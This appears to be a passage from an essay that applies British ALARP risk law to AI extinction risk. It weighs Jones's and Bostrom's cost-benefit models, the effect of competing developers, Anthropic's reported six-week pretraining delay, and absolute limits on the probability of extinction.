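So far we have counted only the money a safeguard costs. But AI might make people much richer and help them live longer, and a safeguard that delays AI also postpones those gains.

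Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compared such gains with a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Under these assumptions, people should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

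How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a number $\gamma$. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. If $\gamma = 1$, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If $\gamma = 2$, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, people should never start, whichever value of $\gamma$ is right. Jones says he made up the two yearly risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

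In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. These are the highest chances of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI brings if it goes well | $\gamma$ close to 1 | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and people might reasonably accept a much larger risk for that.

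Jones's comparison leaves out two things that matter for ALARP. First, his model considers only whether to accept the risk at its current level, though he acknowledges that people might spend money on safety or wait until the risk is lower. A 4% risk that passes his test could still be unlawful under a British-style duty if a cheap safeguard would reduce it to 3%. In a 2024 essay on *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden extended the model to include safety progress during a pause, and his corrected results showed that some delay can be optimal. Second, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would think it much worse.

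Jones (2025) later asked a question closer to ALARP's in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he ignores future generations.

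The draft's central estimate is hard to accept because it seems to count ten years of spending as one. The draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total, but it values the part of the risk that spending could remove at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. On the draft's valuation, spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade is worthwhile if it removes at least a twelfth of a 1% risk. Perhaps it would, but again, nobody has measured how much of the risk such spending would remove.

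### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives much more weight to longer lives. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. If superintelligence could cure ageing, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

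His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a probability $x$ of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

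That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. In both cases the launch comes when the risk is still about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about as many people from a failed launch as would die of other causes while waiting, roughly 2% of the population.

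A 19% chance of killing everyone is nearly 2,000 times HSE's yearly risk limit for the public. Bostrom's result depends heavily on his assumptions about the benefits. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer. An 85-year-old also loses more by waiting than a 20-year-old.

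Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and says he has left future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that postponing the question is reckless if a failed launch would leave nobody to answer it. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

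The objection about preferences is damaging because Bostrom's argument appeals to the interests of the people at risk. They may be wrong about their interests, but a developer would need a strong reason to overrule them on a matter of life and death. Still, people would die from disease during a delay, and a regulator who ignored those deaths would leave out a large part of the harm of waiting.

It is unclear whether British law would count the lost benefits of AI, such as cures, as part of the sacrifice. Asquith described the sacrifice as money, time or trouble, and HSE left Parliament to judge the benefits of nuclear power. The plain proportionality test that Fingleton proposed would allow lost benefits to be counted. If they do count, a disproportion factor of 10 is harder to defend. It was reasonable to weight a worker's life more heavily than an employer's money, but here the factor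 would weight people whom AI might kill ten times as heavily as people whom it might cure. HSE's preference for extra caution about irreversible harm supports some weighting, but not a factor of 10 specifically.

### What is practicable when a rival may go ahead

Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of established standards one of the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. Without such standards, a developer has to return to HSE's two questions: what more could it do, and why has it not done it? Delay is always one answer to the first, since it requires no invention. The usual answer to the second is that a less careful company would build the technology first.

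HSE does not consider whether an employer can afford a safeguard, so losing money to a rival would be a weak excuse for omitting one. But competition can also change how much risk the safeguard removes.

Take two invented companies, where only the first to finish matters. The careful one would build a model with a 1% chance of catastrophe and its rival one with a 2% chance. Each is equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 1.5%. A delay would let the careful company halve its own risk to 0.5%, but would also give the rival a better chance of winning:

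| What happens | Rival's chance of finishing first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays | 50% | 1.5% |
| Careful company delays | 60% | 1.4% |
| Careful company delays | 80% | 1.7% |
| Both delay, and each halves its risk | 50% | 0.75% |

The careful company might achieve very little by waiting alone, or even make matters worse. If the law makes both companies wait, the overall risk is halved. A measure may therefore be reasonably practicable for an industry but not for one company.

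This argument is easy to abuse, because every company can describe itself as the careful one. Under a rule like section 40, the developer would have to prove that claim, and it probably doesn't have the necessary evidence about its rival's progress and safeguards. Restricting one company may also drive work elsewhere. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with secret military programmes and a rush of progress when the pause ends.

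### Anthropic's six weeks

A real delay shows how hard it is to fill in the numbers. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

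In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. By that estimate, the delay does very little to slow the field. But Anthropic also hoped to make its own model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure.

Nobody has published an estimate of how far the delay reduces the chance of extinction, but we can calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the delay. This example uses an invented cost of £5 billion. It also assumes that AI would otherwise have ended all 170,000 daily deaths and that the delay postpones this by two and a half days, so about 425,000 people would die in that time.

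| Cost of the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed, equal weights | Cut needed, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 32 million |
| 425,000 lives | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

If money is the only cost, almost anyone who worries about extinction should favour the delay. Even without a disproportion factor, someone who put the risk from the model at 1% would need to believe only that six weeks of safety work removed one part in 32,000 of that risk. Counting the people who would die during the delay raises the required reduction about 170 times, to one part in 190. That is still a modest amount to expect from six weeks of work, and it rests on the extreme assumption that AI would end every death. On these figures the delay looks reasonable, unless it lets a more dangerous rival take the lead.

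The duty would also require Anthropic to explain why it chose six weeks and not twelve. Each extra week needs its own justification, and the first weeks may fix the easiest problems. Anthropic's delay comes before training, but Bostrom favours a short pause once the most capable system exists over a long one earlier, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can test that system directly. Anthropic's separate plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research is closer to what he recommends.

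### A limit with the duty beneath it

If the weighing is this unreliable, a regulator could use the other half of the British framework and set an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the costs or benefits. A limit on probability works even if the harm is infinite, because the regulator doesn't have to put a value on the loss. It would stop a developer whose own estimate of the extinction risk was 5%, however much a delay cost.

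Koessler and colleagues mention other conditions that avoid putting a price on lives, such as using the best available technology or obtaining the consent of the people affected. A numerical limit is more practical, because a model that uses the best available technology might still be very dangerous, and nobody has a way to obtain consent from 8 billion people.

The choice of limit also determines how much work is left for the duty. At £16,000 trillion for everyone's lives, the expected loss at each possible limit would be:

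| Yearly limit on the chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected loss per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | HSE's individual limit for the public | £1.6 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of HSE's broadly acceptable band | £16 billion |
| 1 in 800 billion | HSE's line for large accidents, extended | £20,000 |
| 1 in a million billion | Kent's limit | £16 |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 would leave an enormous risk, so most of the protection would have to come from the duty, which depends on disputed numbers. At 1 in 800 billion, the duty would hardly matter, because the remaining risk would justify spending only £20,000 a year, or £200,000 with a factor of 10. But no test could show that a model met that limit, so in practice the limit would ban any model that might plausibly cause human extinction. The 1 in 10,000 limit would be easier to use, though mainly for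 rejecting models, since even a rough estimate can show that a risk is too high.

An absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could keep living people from a gamble that is in their interest, if either Jones or Bostrom is right about the benefits. Jones's models with $\gamma$ at 2 or 3 justify one-off risks of 2% to 30%, and Bostrom's calculation justifies higher ones. HSE allows intolerable risks in extraordinary circumstances, and a developer would surely argue that a cure for ageing qualifies. The decision on whether it does would have to belong to someone who does not profit from the launch and who answers to the people it might kill.
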